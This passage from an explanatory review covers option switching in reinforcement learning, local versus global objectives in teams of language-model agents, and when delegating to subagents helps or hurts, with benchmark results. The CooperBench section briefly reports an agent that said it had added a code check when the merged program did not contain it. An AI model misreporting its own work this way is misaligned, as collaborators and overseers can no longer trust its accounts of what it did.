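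If the agent also learns when its options should end, it can be left without any useful ones. Klissarov and colleagues note that it may learn to end every option after a single step. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) prevents this by penalizing the agent for ending an option. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, such a penalty can speed up learning but may lead to a suboptimal policy.

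Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, point out that if the penalty for switching options is too low, the agent still switches excessively, and if it is too high, the agent can't adapt. The agent can't find the right penalty by maximising its reward, because every penalty reduces the total, so the best one would be zero. They instead train the penalty to match how much better the current option is than the best alternative, or to be zero if it is no better. They tested this in a navigation task in which the goal moved after 250 attempts. Agents with the trained penalty succeeded in 52% of the first ten attempts after the move, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed penalty.

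Switching sometimes reduces the agent's return, for example because it takes time to put away one set of tools and take out another. If the switch itself reduces the return by c, the agent should switch only when V(s) − Q(s, o) is greater than c. Mankowitz and colleagues use a similar margin to keep options from becoming too short.

A margin also helps when the agent's estimates are unreliable. Suppose the best available subtask takes 20 steps, and at each step the agent has a 5% chance of wrongly judging another subtask to be better. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken switch is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A mistaken switch matters little if the agent can switch back at once without losing anything, but it is serious if each switch wastes half-finished work. Liu and Jing warn that reconsidering may not help when the higher-level policy is still far from optimal,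 since their theorem then no longer applies.

An agent can also compromise by reconsidering only at intervals. Suppose a review costs r, circumstances change λ times a day on average, and an outdated choice costs L a day. If the agent reviews its choice every T days and changes are rare, each change goes unnoticed for about T/2 days. The daily cost is then roughly

r/T + λLT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2r/(λL)). If the warehouse ships 100 parcels a day and the wrong box costs 2 per parcel, L is 200. With a tariff change about once in 300 days and a cost of 600 per review, the best interval is about 42 days, far shorter than the warehouse's wait from January to December. If the carrier announced its tariff changes, the warehouse could do better still by reviewing the box only when an announcement arrived.

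## Language-model agents that each control part of one solution

The warehouse's review interval balances the effort of a review against the harm of relying on outdated facts. Agents that work on one solution at the same time have a similar problem, because the facts each agent relies on include what the others are doing. *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) studies teams in which each language-model agent owns one part of a shared solution, such as a module of a program or the routes of a few robots. The paper's theory covers what an agent needs to know about the other parts and how a coordinator can safely combine the agents' work.

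### What a local objective misses

Ilin and Richtárik measure a complete solution by its global loss F, which is lower for better solutions. An agent's local objective L is also a loss, but it depends only on the agent's own part. Suppose the agent considers replacing its part while every other part stays the same. The exact correction for that replacement is

correction = change in F − change in L

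An agent that adds the exact correction to the local change gets the true effect on the whole solution, so it ranks its options correctly.

In the smallest example, a module passes its own tests but returns its output in a format that another module can't read. Repairing the format raises the local loss by 1 and lowers the global loss by 1, so the correction for the repair is −2. Without the correction, a more thorough search makes the agent more certain to keep the bad format. Testing the whole program can block harmful changes, but it doesn't lead the agent to the repair.

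### One round of work

At the start of a round, every agent receives the same copy of the solution. Each searches privately for a version of its own part with a better corrected score and submits the best it finds. A checker then inserts each proposal separately into the shared solution and calculates how much the global loss falls. Finally, a coordinator decides which of the improving proposals to accept.

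*Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (Li, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) gives the example of a program that must apply a discount exactly once. Either the pricing module or the checkout module could apply it, but at first neither does. The receipt also has an unrelated defect. The program's loss is 3, and three agents each propose an edit. Accepting all three edits could repeat Ana and Ben's mistake.

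| Edits accepted | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Pricing only | 1 |
| Checkout only | 1 |
| Receipt only | 2 |
| All three | 2 |
| Pricing and receipt | 0 |

If the coordinator accepts all three edits, the program applies the discount twice.

To avoid this, the coordinator can divide the parts into groups so that no term of the loss depends on two parts in the same group. The gains within a group then add up exactly. With κ groups, the group with the largest gain accounts for at least 1/κ of the total gain across all groups. In this example, pricing and receipt form one group with a gain of 3, and checkout forms another with a gain of 2.

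Overlapping groups can improve the guarantee. Suppose five parts form a ring and each interacts with its two neighbours. Sorting them into separate groups that keep neighbours apart takes three groups, which guarantees a third of the gains. The ring also has five overlapping pairs of parts that are not neighbours, and each part belongs to two of these pairs. The average pair therefore contains two fifths of the gains, and the best pair contains at least that much. Li and colleagues proved that no rule for choosing among the submitted proposals can guarantee more than this method. In their code-repair experiments, merging every useful edit created conflicts that made the program fail, and checked merging resolved those conflicts.

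### How quickly the team improves

Let the gap be the difference between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. Ilin and Richtárik proved that after K rounds

expected gap ≤ (1 − α)^K × starting gap + (B/α) × [1 − (1 − α)^K]

where α = μ × q / κ. On average, each round removes at least a fraction α of the remaining gap, apart from an amount B that the team may lose because of errors in the corrections. As the rounds continue, the first term shrinks to zero and the second approaches B/α, which is called the error floor.

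The three factors in α describe different things:

- μ depends on the task. If each agent made the best change it could make alone, the separate gains would add up to at least μ times the gap.
- q is the fraction of the available improvement, by its corrected objective, that an agent finds in its private search.
- 1/κ is the share of the gains that the coordinator is sure to keep.

More private search raises only q. To see why it can't remove the floor, let e* be the size of the correction's error for an agent's best possible change, and e its average size for the change the agent actually proposes. If q is the same for every agent, the floor is

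B/α = sum over agents of (e* + e/q) / μ

Suppose a team has three agents, with μ = 0.6, q = 0.5, e* = 0 and e = 4. The floor is 3 × 8 / 0.6 = 40. If every agent searched perfectly, q would be 1 and the floor would fall to 20, and only better corrections could lower it further.

The floor limits only what the theorem guarantees, so a team may do better. An error does no harm if the same candidate still scores best. Ilin and Richtárik showed both effects in an artificial task with 48 yes-or-no choices divided among six simple search programs. The starting gap was 58.6. With exact corrections, all 2,000 runs reached the optimum. They then added fixed-size errors to the numbers that made up the corrections. Errors of 0.5 changed nothing, but errors of 2 left an average gap of 30.0 when each program searched for 8 steps per round, and 29.8 when it searched for 32.

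More private search can still save time by reducing the number of rounds. If combining the work takes as long as 20 private steps, the same task with exact corrections takes 1,296 units of time when the programs combine their work after every step, 177 when they combine it every 64 steps, and 296 when they combine it every 128. When combining takes little time, the theory's estimate of the best interval has the same square-root form as the warehouse's review interval.

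The theorem requires μ to be greater than zero, which rules out tasks in which a team can get stuck at a person-by-person optimum that is not the best joint plan. Ana and Ben were stuck at such an optimum, with a gap of 3, when both their modules used the old data format. Even with exact corrections, each agent would submit the module it already had, so the coordinator would have nothing to combine. Ilin and Richtárik suggest giving two agents' parts to one agent after a stall, or asking each agent for several candidates, including some that do not help alone, but they did not test either idea.

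### Why a robot should wait

Ilin and Richtárik considered software as a test for their method but chose robot routing. Well-designed programs keep their modules separate, so strong coupling appears mainly in large systems, and nobody knows the best possible version of those systems. In each time step, or tick, a robot moves one square or waits. Two robots collide if they occupy the same square at the same tick or swap squares. A plan's loss is the sum of the robots' arrival times, plus 100 for each collision.

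Suppose robots A and B can both arrive at tick 2, but their routes meet in the middle.

| B's choice | A arrives | B arrives | Collision penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move at once | 2 | 2 | 100 | 104 |
| Wait one tick | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

If B's agent doesn't know about A, it will move at once, because arriving at 2 is better than arriving at 3. Once both robots plan to move, the correction for waiting is −100. The corrected change is 1 − 100 = −99, so the agent should wait.

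### Nine robots and three agents

The main experiment had nine robots on a grid of 256 squares with walls, and a limit of 48 ticks. Each robot that failed to arrive added 148 plus its remaining distance to the loss. Every run started with all the robots standing still, which gave a loss of 1,476. The shortest routes add up to 144, and a conventional route-finding program found a plan with that loss and no collisions, so 144 is the optimum.

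Three agents, all running OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, controlled three robots each and had up to three attempts per round. Their corrections were incomplete. An agent received no information about another agent's robot until the checker found a collision between that robot and one of its own. After that, the agent's prompt included the other robot's current route, and the software scoring its attempts counted collisions between the two robots.

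Any two agents' robots could collide, so the basic method accepted only one agent's proposal per round. A second version checked every combination of proposals and accepted the best, and a third accepted all of them without checking and kept the best plan it had seen. The researchers compared these teams with a single agent that saw all nine robots and changed one route at a time. They also compared them with three such agents working in parallel, where the best of the three answers became the new plan each round. A run ended when its plan delivered every robot without a collision and was within 9 of the optimum, or when the method had stopped making progress.

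The table gives average results on two maps. The second map's optimum was 147. Each method had 20 runs per map, except the team without corrections, which had 10.

| Method | Safe runs, map 1 | Loss above optimum, map 1 | Search time, map 1 | Safe runs, map 2 | Loss above optimum, map 2 | Search time, map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 100% | 12.0 | 613 s | 95% | 19.5 | 538 s |
| Three single agents in parallel | 95% | 18.9 | 326 s | 90% | 21.6 | 326 s |
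| Team, one proposal per round | 100% | 5.9 | 481 s | 100% | 7.2 | 482 s |
| Team, best checked combination | 100% | 5.4 | 340 s | 100% | 12.8 | 310 s |
| Team, everything accepted unchecked | 100% | 5.0 | 601 s | 95% | 10.1 | 424 s |
| Team without corrections | 0% | 313.1 | 326 s | 20% | 181.4 | 178 s |

The corrections made by far the largest difference. On the first map, the agents without them delivered all nine robots in every run but left between one and five collisions. Excluding collision penalties, their plans were only 3.1 above the optimum, so the agents had done their own parts well. In six of the ten runs, the plan stopped changing because every agent had already found the best routes by its local objective. The coordinator still checked every proposal, but no agent had a reason to propose the change the team needed.

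This comparison removed both the information about other robots and the corrected scoring of the agents' attempts. It shows that the agents needed some way to take the other parts of the solution into account, but not whether the information alone would have been enough.

The team's advantage over a single agent was much smaller. Its plans were reliably better on the first map. On the second, its median plan was better, but the difference in averages could be due to chance. The team also cost more ($0.23 per run on the first map, compared with $0.16 for the single agent), and it saved time only because its agents worked in parallel. If they had given the same answers one after another, the search would have taken 854 seconds, longer than the single agent's 613.

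A better prompt helped the single agent more than dividing the work among a team did. With an earlier prompt that left the model to work out where most robots would be at each tick, the single agent finished 22.8 above the optimum on the first map. A prompt that listed every robot's position at every tick reduced this to 12.0, and the team with the same style of prompt reached 5.9. The single agent also needed to work in small pieces. With the earlier prompt, it found a safe plan in only one run out of ten when it had to write all nine routes in every answer.

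### A repair that was worth nothing locally

One of the team's runs on the first map shows how a correction works. After three rounds the loss was 244, which was 100 above the optimum because of a single collision. Robots 1 and 8, which belonged to different agents, swapped squares at tick 11. The checker had already reported a collision between them, so robot 1's agent could see robot 8's route.

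In the fourth round, the agent moved robot 1 to a different route with the same arrival time, tick 20. The robots' paths still crossed on the map, but the robots no longer met. The agent's local loss did not change, so an agent without the correction would have had no reason to switch. The correction was −100, and the global loss fell from 244 to 144, the optimum.

### Keeping more of the agents' work

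Accepting only one proposal per round often discarded other useful ones. On the first map, at least one rejected proposal would also have lowered the loss in 79 of the 121 rounds that improved the plan. Checking every combination of a round's proposals took at most seven checks and shortened the average search by about 30%. Accepting every proposal unchecked did not help, because the plan got worse in 32 of 185 rounds.

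Faster merging may have made results worse on the second map, where six runs of the best-combination team stopped short of the target, compared with one run of the basic team. That difference could be chance. The merging rule did not reject any useful change in those six runs. Some agents found no improvement, while others proposed routes that hit robots missing from their corrections.

The coupling also changed as the work progressed. In the first round on the first map, 34 of 58 pairs of improving proposals conflicted, meaning the two together gained less than the sum of their separate gains. Once a plan was safe, usually no more than one agent could still improve it, so few proposals could conflict. A coordinator that plans for the worst possible coupling throughout will therefore be too cautious for most of a run.

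This caution also weakens the convergence bound. Ilin and Richtárik measured μ, q and the correction errors in each run. On average, an agent's search captured about two thirds of the available improvement. The average correction error fell from about 100 in the first round, the penalty for one unknown collision, to a few units by the sixth or seventh. With these measurements, the bound held in every round, but on the first map it allowed a final gap of 254, while the actual gap averaged 5.9. The theory explains why the teams improved and where they lost progress, but it predicts the final gap poorly.

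### Six agents on two floors

The researchers then treated the two maps as two floors of one building, with 18 robots and a team of six agents. The target was to be safe and within 9 of the optimum on both floors. The table shows medians over 20 runs.

| Method | Runs that met the target | Loss above optimum | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 9 | 22.5 | 1,200 s |
| Six single agents in parallel | 16 | 15.5 | 511 s |
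| Team of six, one proposal per floor per round | 19 | 11 | 595 s |

All of these runs ended with safe plans, while none of the ten runs without corrections did. The team took about half as long as the single agent and found better plans.

However, robots on different floors could never meet, so the larger task was no more tightly coupled than the smaller ones. The researchers assembled the team's results by pairing its earlier runs on the two maps, without calling the model again. Each team agent saw only its own floor, while the single agent had to read about both. The result shows that dividing a task helps when its parts don't interact, as with Simon's faulty lock, but not that teams cope better as more parts interact.

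### What it costs to learn a correction

An agent can learn a correction from its mistakes or gather the information in advance. Ilin and Richtárik compared these approaches in SQLite, a widely used database engine, with an ordinary program making the decisions. Each query connected two groups of records through a table of links and could start from either group. Starting from the group with fewer links was faster, but the program did not have the link counts beforehand. It could count the links first, or it could run the query, record how many links it read, and use that number the next time the group appeared.

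| Queries | Learning from results | Counting first |
|---|---|---|
| 48, with a few costly groups that kept recurring | 4.92 ms | 7.53 ms |
| 192, with the same pattern | 15.74 ms | 18.71 ms |
| 48, with many costly groups that rarely recurred | 17.13 ms | 10.45 ms |

Learning from results took less work when the program needed only a few facts and could reuse them. Over the longer series, counting in advance became more competitive because the program could reuse the counts too. The researchers designed the queries to show this trade-off, so the figures are weak evidence of how often each approach would do better in ordinary use.

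The routing agents found out about another robot only after proposing a route that collided with it, so they had to learn from mistakes. This was safe because every collision happened in a simulation. The checker could also calculate the loss of any plan exactly, which few real projects can do. If a program's tests omit a requirement, a change can pass them and still damage the program. The researchers also used the known optimum to decide when a run could stop. A team working on an open-ended problem would not know the optimum, so it would not know when to finish. All the language-model evidence comes from one model on two maps and their combination, and a stronger model might plan all nine routes well without a team.

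### Choosing goals without negotiation

Agents can sometimes avoid conflicts without a coordinator to check their proposals. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) studied groups of two to six robots that each had to reach a different goal on a grid. The team's score was the number of steps until the last robot arrived. Each robot's agent saw the whole map, ranked the goals, and exchanged rankings with the other agents once.

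Two robots often chose the same goal. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (Ismayilov, Meriaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that settles such conflicts with a fixed rule, such as giving the goal to the lower-numbered robot. This rule doesn't account for where the other robot must then go. Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. If robot 1 takes G, robot 2 must go to H, and the team finishes in 8 steps. If robot 2 takes G, robot 1 travels 2 steps further, but the team finishes in 5.

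Sinishaw and colleagues asked each agent in a conflict to name the robot that should get the goal, without seeing the other agents' answers. In the prompt, they gave every agent the same costs and told it that the others were copies of the same model. If the agents disagreed, they waited a step and tried once more. If they disagreed again, the software chose at random.

The design suits copies of a model because the agents only have to name a winner and can succeed by giving the same answer, even though the robots need different goals. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in games without communication. Copies of a model often did well when they had to choose the same action, but copies of several open-weight models came close to the worst possible result when they had to choose different actions.

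The goal-assignment experiment used seven open-weight models on 100 maps, with five trials per map, and produced 8,511 conflicts. For comparison, the researchers repeated each trial with the same initial rankings but gave every contested goal to the lower-numbered robot.

| Model | Agreed at the first attempt | Average steps, fixed rule | Average steps, agents decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
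| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

The best possible assignment took 13.17 steps on average. A greedy rule, which sends each robot to its nearest goal and settles ties by number, took 16.11 steps without using a language model. Letting the agents decide helped every model on average, but both Llama models were still slower than the greedy rule.

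Poor initial rankings caused only part of the trouble. Under the fixed rule, Qwen's robots were about as slow as the Llama models' robots. When the agents settled conflicts themselves, Qwen's robots finished 2.8 steps sooner, but each Llama model's robots finished only about 1 step sooner, probably because the Llama agents disagreed so often. Compared with either Gemma model's agents, Qwen's agents still had more than twice as many conflicts to settle (1,497) and finished more than a step and a half later.

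## When handing work to subagents helps and when it hurts

In the routing experiments, the researchers decided in advance which agent controlled which robots. In many working systems, an agent itself decides how to divide the work, partway through a task. It writes a short instruction for a subagent, which does the work in its own context and sends back a summary. After a subagent searches forty documents, the first agent may receive only a few paragraphs, so its context stays short and contains little that it doesn't need.

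Delegation can hurt because no agent sees all the work. Suppose an agent building a booking site hands the calendar to one subagent and the payment page to another. The first subagent writes dates with the day first, and the second reads them with the month first. Each part passes its own tests, but a customer who books 3 April pays for 4 March. The main agent did not specify the order of dates in either instruction, and neither subagent had any reason to mention it in a summary.

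### Where a task comes apart

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell which parts of a task an agent can hand over. The method represents a completed task as a graph, with a point for each step and an arrow from each step to any later step that needs it. A step needs an earlier one if deleting the earlier one from the agent's record would noticeably lower the expected result of what the agent does next. An arrow is a bridge edge if removing it would split the graph into two unconnected pieces.

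In an invented example, the warehouse asks an agent to choose a carrier and set up the labels.

| Step | What the agent does | Earlier steps it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the carriers' tariffs | None |
| 2 | Calculates what a typical parcel would cost with each carrier | 1 |
| 3 | Checks the surcharges and chooses a carrier | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Looks up that carrier's label format | 3 |
| 5 | Writes a program that prints labels | 4 |
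| 6 | Tests the labels against the format | 4, 5 |

The arrow from step 3 to step 4 is the only bridge. Removing it would disconnect steps 1 to 3 from steps 4 to 6, so a subagent could do the last three steps knowing only the carrier's name. Removing the arrow from step 2 to step 3 would not split the graph, because step 1 still connects to both. If the label must also show a price band from the tariffs, step 5 also depends on step 1, and the graph has no bridges. A subagent that knew only the carrier's name would then leave out the band.

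Cutting a task at a bridge reduces how much text the agents have to carry. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to an agent's record, and the agent carries its whole record into every later step. In a six-step task, a single agent carries nothing at step 1, 1,000 tokens at step 2 and so on up to 5,000 at step 6, for a total of 15,000. If a subagent takes over after step 3, each agent carries 3,000 tokens of its own record. The subagent also carries the 1,000 tokens from step 3 through each of its three steps, which adds 3,000 and brings the total to 9,000. The saving is much larger in long tasks. Over a hundred steps, a single agent would carry 4.95 million tokens, while ten agents doing ten steps each, with one bridge between each agent and the next, would carry 540,000.

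Yuan and colleagues proved that a cut at a bridge never increases this cost. In a single context, every step after the cut carries everything from before it, whereas a subagent carries only the result that crosses the bridge. They acknowledge that the argument doesn't account for other ways to save space, such as compressing a long context. It also leaves out the effort of writing instructions and summaries.

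When a task is split at a bridge, the second agent will have what it needs, but the first agent may not have made the best choice for the second. For the robot in the two-door room, the route through the second room depends on the first room only in which door the robot arrives at, so the graph of its journey has a bridge there. A subagent told only to leave the first room would still take the near door and make the whole trip longer. An agent that splits a task at a bridge therefore still has to tell the subagent which ways of finishing the subtask it prefers.

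### Predicting the cut before doing the work

The complete graph exists only once the task is finished, but an agent has to decide whether to delegate while it is still working. Yuan and colleagues' method, SAIGE, predicts dependencies one step at a time. If it estimates that only one later step will need the current result, and that this link is a bridge in the graph so far, it creates a subagent for what follows. The parent agent waits, and if the subagent fails, the parent records the failure and tries again. Agents fetch earlier results when they need them, so they don't have to predict every dependency at the start.

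A wrong prediction about how to divide the work can stall the whole task. In one test, agents had to build the video game Doom for a simulated processor. The correct build settings depended on the simulator's memory layout, but the predicted division left out that dependency. The build agent kept adjusting settings that were not the problem, and the testing agent kept asking for another build. Neither could end the loop, although both acted sensibly given what they knew.

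The researchers looked at where several methods divided the work on a set of everyday tasks, and compared those places with bridges the researchers marked afterwards. SAIGE scored 0.66 on a measure combining the share of its predicted bridges that were real with the share of real bridges it found. The best rival did about as well, but a larger share of SAIGE's predicted bridges were real, and that share was the better guide to a method's score per token. A false bridge can leave a subagent waiting for information that never arrives. Missing a real bridge can also stall the work, as happened to the agents building Doom.

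### The same methods on four kinds of task

Yuan and colleagues compared SAIGE with a single agent and three general multi-agent methods on four benchmarks. All ran on the same software, and teams were limited to four agents. Terminal Bench 2.1 contains difficult command-line tasks, and NL2Repo requires building a complete program from one written specification. Deep Research Bench II scores research reports, and AgentIF-OneDay contains everyday tasks with detailed instructions. The table gives the scores.

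| Model and method | Terminal Bench 2.1 | NL2Repo | Deep Research Bench II | AgentIF-OneDay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, single agent | 76.71 | 48.74 | 51.49 | 53.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, TDAG | 71.49 | 47.37 | 54.43 | 59.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DynTaskMAS | 68.27 | 44.15 | 53.44 | 65.85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Graph-of-Agents | 67.47 | 41.04 | 48.40 | 52.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SAIGE | 75.50 | 49.23 | 55.23 | 71.80 |
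| GPT-5.6 Luna, single agent | 77.11 | 54.06 | 52.75 | 62.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, TDAG | 73.09 | 51.16 | 54.18 | 66.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, DynTaskMAS | 71.89 | 52.27 | 54.05 | 67.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Graph-of-Agents | 69.07 | 45.38 | 50.92 | 62.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SAIGE | 75.10 | 53.25 | 55.67 | 74.36 |

The three general methods lost to the single agent on both programming benchmarks with both models. On the other two benchmarks, TDAG, DynTaskMAS and SAIGE all beat the single agent. The researchers explain the difference by saying that programming steps often depend on results from much earlier, so those tasks have few bridges, while research and everyday tasks separate more easily. They illustrate this with one detailed record of each kind of task.

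Graph-of-Agents is the exception. It did worse than the single agent on all four benchmarks with DeepSeek and on three with Luna, so not every team does well on a task that divides well. The comparison may have put this method at a disadvantage, because it originally combined different models, and here every agent ran the same model in a different role.

On the programming tasks, SAIGE's main achievement was avoiding most of the loss. Its scores there were within about two points of the single agent's, too close to tell which did better. Its large gains came on AgentIF-OneDay, probably more because its context was cleaner than because it read less. With DeepSeek, the team read 185 million tokens and the single agent 189 million. On the research benchmark, the team read about 2% less than the single agent but wrote nearly three times as much. When the researchers examined low-scoring runs,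 they found that single agents on these two benchmarks more often lost track of the work as the context grew and stopped before it was complete. Teams on the programming tasks more often got stuck in loops like the one over Doom.

Larger teams did not keep improving. The next table shows how SAIGE's results with DeepSeek changed with the maximum number of agents.

| Maximum agents | Deep Research Bench II | AgentIF-OneDay |
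|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.18 | 62.46 |
| 3 | 54.95 | 69.27 |
| 4 | 55.23 | 71.80 |
| 5 | 52.94 | 67.32 |
| 6 | 53.74 | 64.02 |

On the research tasks, the team read more than twice as many tokens with six agents as with four, and scored lower. Letting subagents create subagents also hurt. On AgentIF-OneDay, a second level reduced the four-agent score to 66.39, and a third reduced it to 63.17. Its task graphs had 2.82 bridges on average, and cutting a graph at every bridge produces one more piece than there are bridges, or about four. That fits the peak at four agents, but scores also peaked at four on the research tasks, for which the researchers report no bridge count.

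### When coordination uses up the budget

A team can do worse than a single agent even if its members never make incompatible choices, because messages take effort that could have gone into the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents that had the same tools, instructions and total budget. The study covered nine models from 2025 in four team designs. In one design, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers. In the others, the agents reported to an orchestrator, debated as equals, or did some of both.

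| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Worst team design | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

The last two columns show relative changes. For example, the best team raised the financial score from 34.9% to 63.1%. On average across all designs and benchmarks, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%).

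The Minecraft task shows how dividing work can waste effort. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents' choices didn't conflict, but the team used part of a fixed budget on messages. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could study the news while others studied company filings and operations, and each returned information the others lacked.

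Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent scored above about 45%. That threshold is probably not general. Yuan and colleagues' single agents scored 53.57 and 62.25 on AgentIF-OneDay, and SAIGE raised both scores by more than ten points. The two studies measure success differently, but the comparison suggests checking whether a task can be divided before considering how well a single agent already does on it.

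They also estimate that errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked separately and 4.4 times when an orchestrator checked the results. These numbers measure extra work in the agents' records, but the teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as the single agents. Error multiplication did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

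### When the choices themselves clash

Isolating the effect of conflicting choices requires tasks that a single agent could complete alone, and enough budget for every agent. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 such tasks, built from real software projects. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same program. They worked on separate copies and saw only their own assignments, but could message each other at any time. Software then merged their changes and tested both features. The researchers had written a joint solution for every set of features, so the features themselves were compatible.

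Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. A single agent that had to add both features succeeded about twice as often. Each agent could take 100 actions, and raising that limit did not help, so the limit does not explain the difference.

Letting the agents message each other did not close the gap either, although they spent up to a fifth of their steps on it. Messages made the agents less likely to edit the same lines, especially if they started with a plan. Pairs that sent a plan in their first turn had merge conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others. But they were no more likely to end up with a working program. In one case, two agents agreed exactly who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. Their edits merged without conflict, but the program failed, much as the booking site would.

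Even here, clashing choices account for only part of the loss. The researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 42%, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but worked as if the partner's work would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had said it would. One agent said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the merged program did not contain the check. Better coordination would help with this kind of failure only by exposing it sooner, because the agent did not do its own part. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down, such as when nobody answered a question.

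In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Success should fall somewhat if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If every feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, three would all work 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual rates were well below these, which is consistent with more clashes in larger groups.

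These agents were equals, and neither knew the other's assignment. A parent agent that assigns both features can see that they involve the same code and include the shared requirements in both sets of instructions. This would serve as a correction, like the collision reports that mattered so much in the routing experiment. It works only if the parent notices the overlap, which it may not, because it delegated partly to avoid reading the code closely.

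### Lost information and weak models

Many failures of agent teams have little to do with incompatible choices. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 1,600 annotated runs of seven multi-agent systems and sorts the failures into 14 types. System design faults made up 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents 32.3%, and faulty or missing checks 23.5%. Only the misalignment category concerns how agents interact, and even it includes agents acting against their own stated reasoning, which a single agent can also do.

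These percentages count failures, so they do not show how much each cause lowered a team's score. One run can also fail in several connected ways, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lets its categories overlap.

Weak models can also cause failures by formatting their answers incorrectly. Some systems require a fixed format, for example when a model lists the agents to recruit. *MASLab* (2025) examined one such system using a model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and found that bad formatting caused more than half of the wrong results on each of two sets of test questions (53% and 57%). A better model or software that accepts imperfect formatting could prevent those errors without changing how the agents divide the work.

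The first agent can also lose information when it combines the subagents' results. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators, which divided a task, chose a model for each subagent and combined the results. The orchestrators could not use tools or solve the task themselves. A language model graded how well each one divided, assigned and combined the work. Combining received the lowest grades overall, and the weaker models had particular trouble with it.

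One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was tested both as an orchestrator and alone, averaging 33.05 with subagents and 23.76 without them. Its score improved most on answering questions about collections of more than 24 documents, rising from 16.10 to 40.36, which fits the idea that delegation helps most when there is too much to read. But its score on downloading sets of files fell from 40.11 to 34.30 with subagents.

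The orchestrator could call on several other models, so some of Haiku's improvement might have come from finding a better model for each task. That can't explain all of it, because choosing the strongest model in the pool for each task and having it work alone would have averaged only 26.6. The rest must come from something else about the team, such as how the work was divided or the extra computation that several subagents can use.

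### Changing the division

If agents clash or duplicate one another's work, dividing the work differently may help more than improving the messages between them. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux 6.9 kernel for three kinds of processor.

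No agent directed the others. As InfoQ (2026) explains, an agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the software made the second agent choose another. This keeps agents from working on the same task as long as there are separate tasks to claim. Compiling Linux was a single task, and according to teaching slides from UT Austin, all 16 agents ran into the same bug and their fixes overlapped and conflicted.

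The solution was to compile most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler. Each agent used the new compiler on a different set of files, so a failure pointed to those files. The agents now had different bugs to fix, although the overall objective had not changed.

The company Cursor reports that hundreds of agents worked on one program for weeks and made real progress. Fortune (2026) describes the arrangement as a software team of planners, workers and judges. Cursor still calls coordination "a hard problem" and has to restart its agents periodically because they drift from the task. Neither project included a controlled comparison with a single agent, so they show that large teams can build working software, but not that a team was the cheapest or most reliable way to do it.

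According to the slides, Carlini's division separates bugs cleanly only if they are independent. Suppose two files each work when GCC compiles the other, but fail when the new compiler handles both. If those files belong to different agents, each agent will find that its own file works, and the fault will appear only when someone compiles both with the new compiler.

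## Documented cases in which a subtask's measure displaced the goal

When two files work separately and fail together, the failure alone does not reveal its cause. Somebody may have written a bad file, or the customer may have asked for the wrong program. Three questions help to tell whether a local objective got in the way of the overall one:

- Did whoever made the choice know the overall objective? If not, the fault may lie with the person who stated it.
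- Was the choice good by the subtask's own measure? If not, it was a plain error.
- Would someone with the whole task in view, and only the facts available at the time, have chosen differently? If not, the bad result was unavoidable or bad luck.

The bulky box passes this test when the carrier charges by volume, because it saved the packing department money but cost the warehouse more overall. It fails if the manager chose it in January, before the carrier changed its tariff, because anyone considering the warehouse's total costs at the time would have made the same choice. Narrow bracketing in laboratory experiments passes, because people who judged two gambles separately often ended up with a worse pair.

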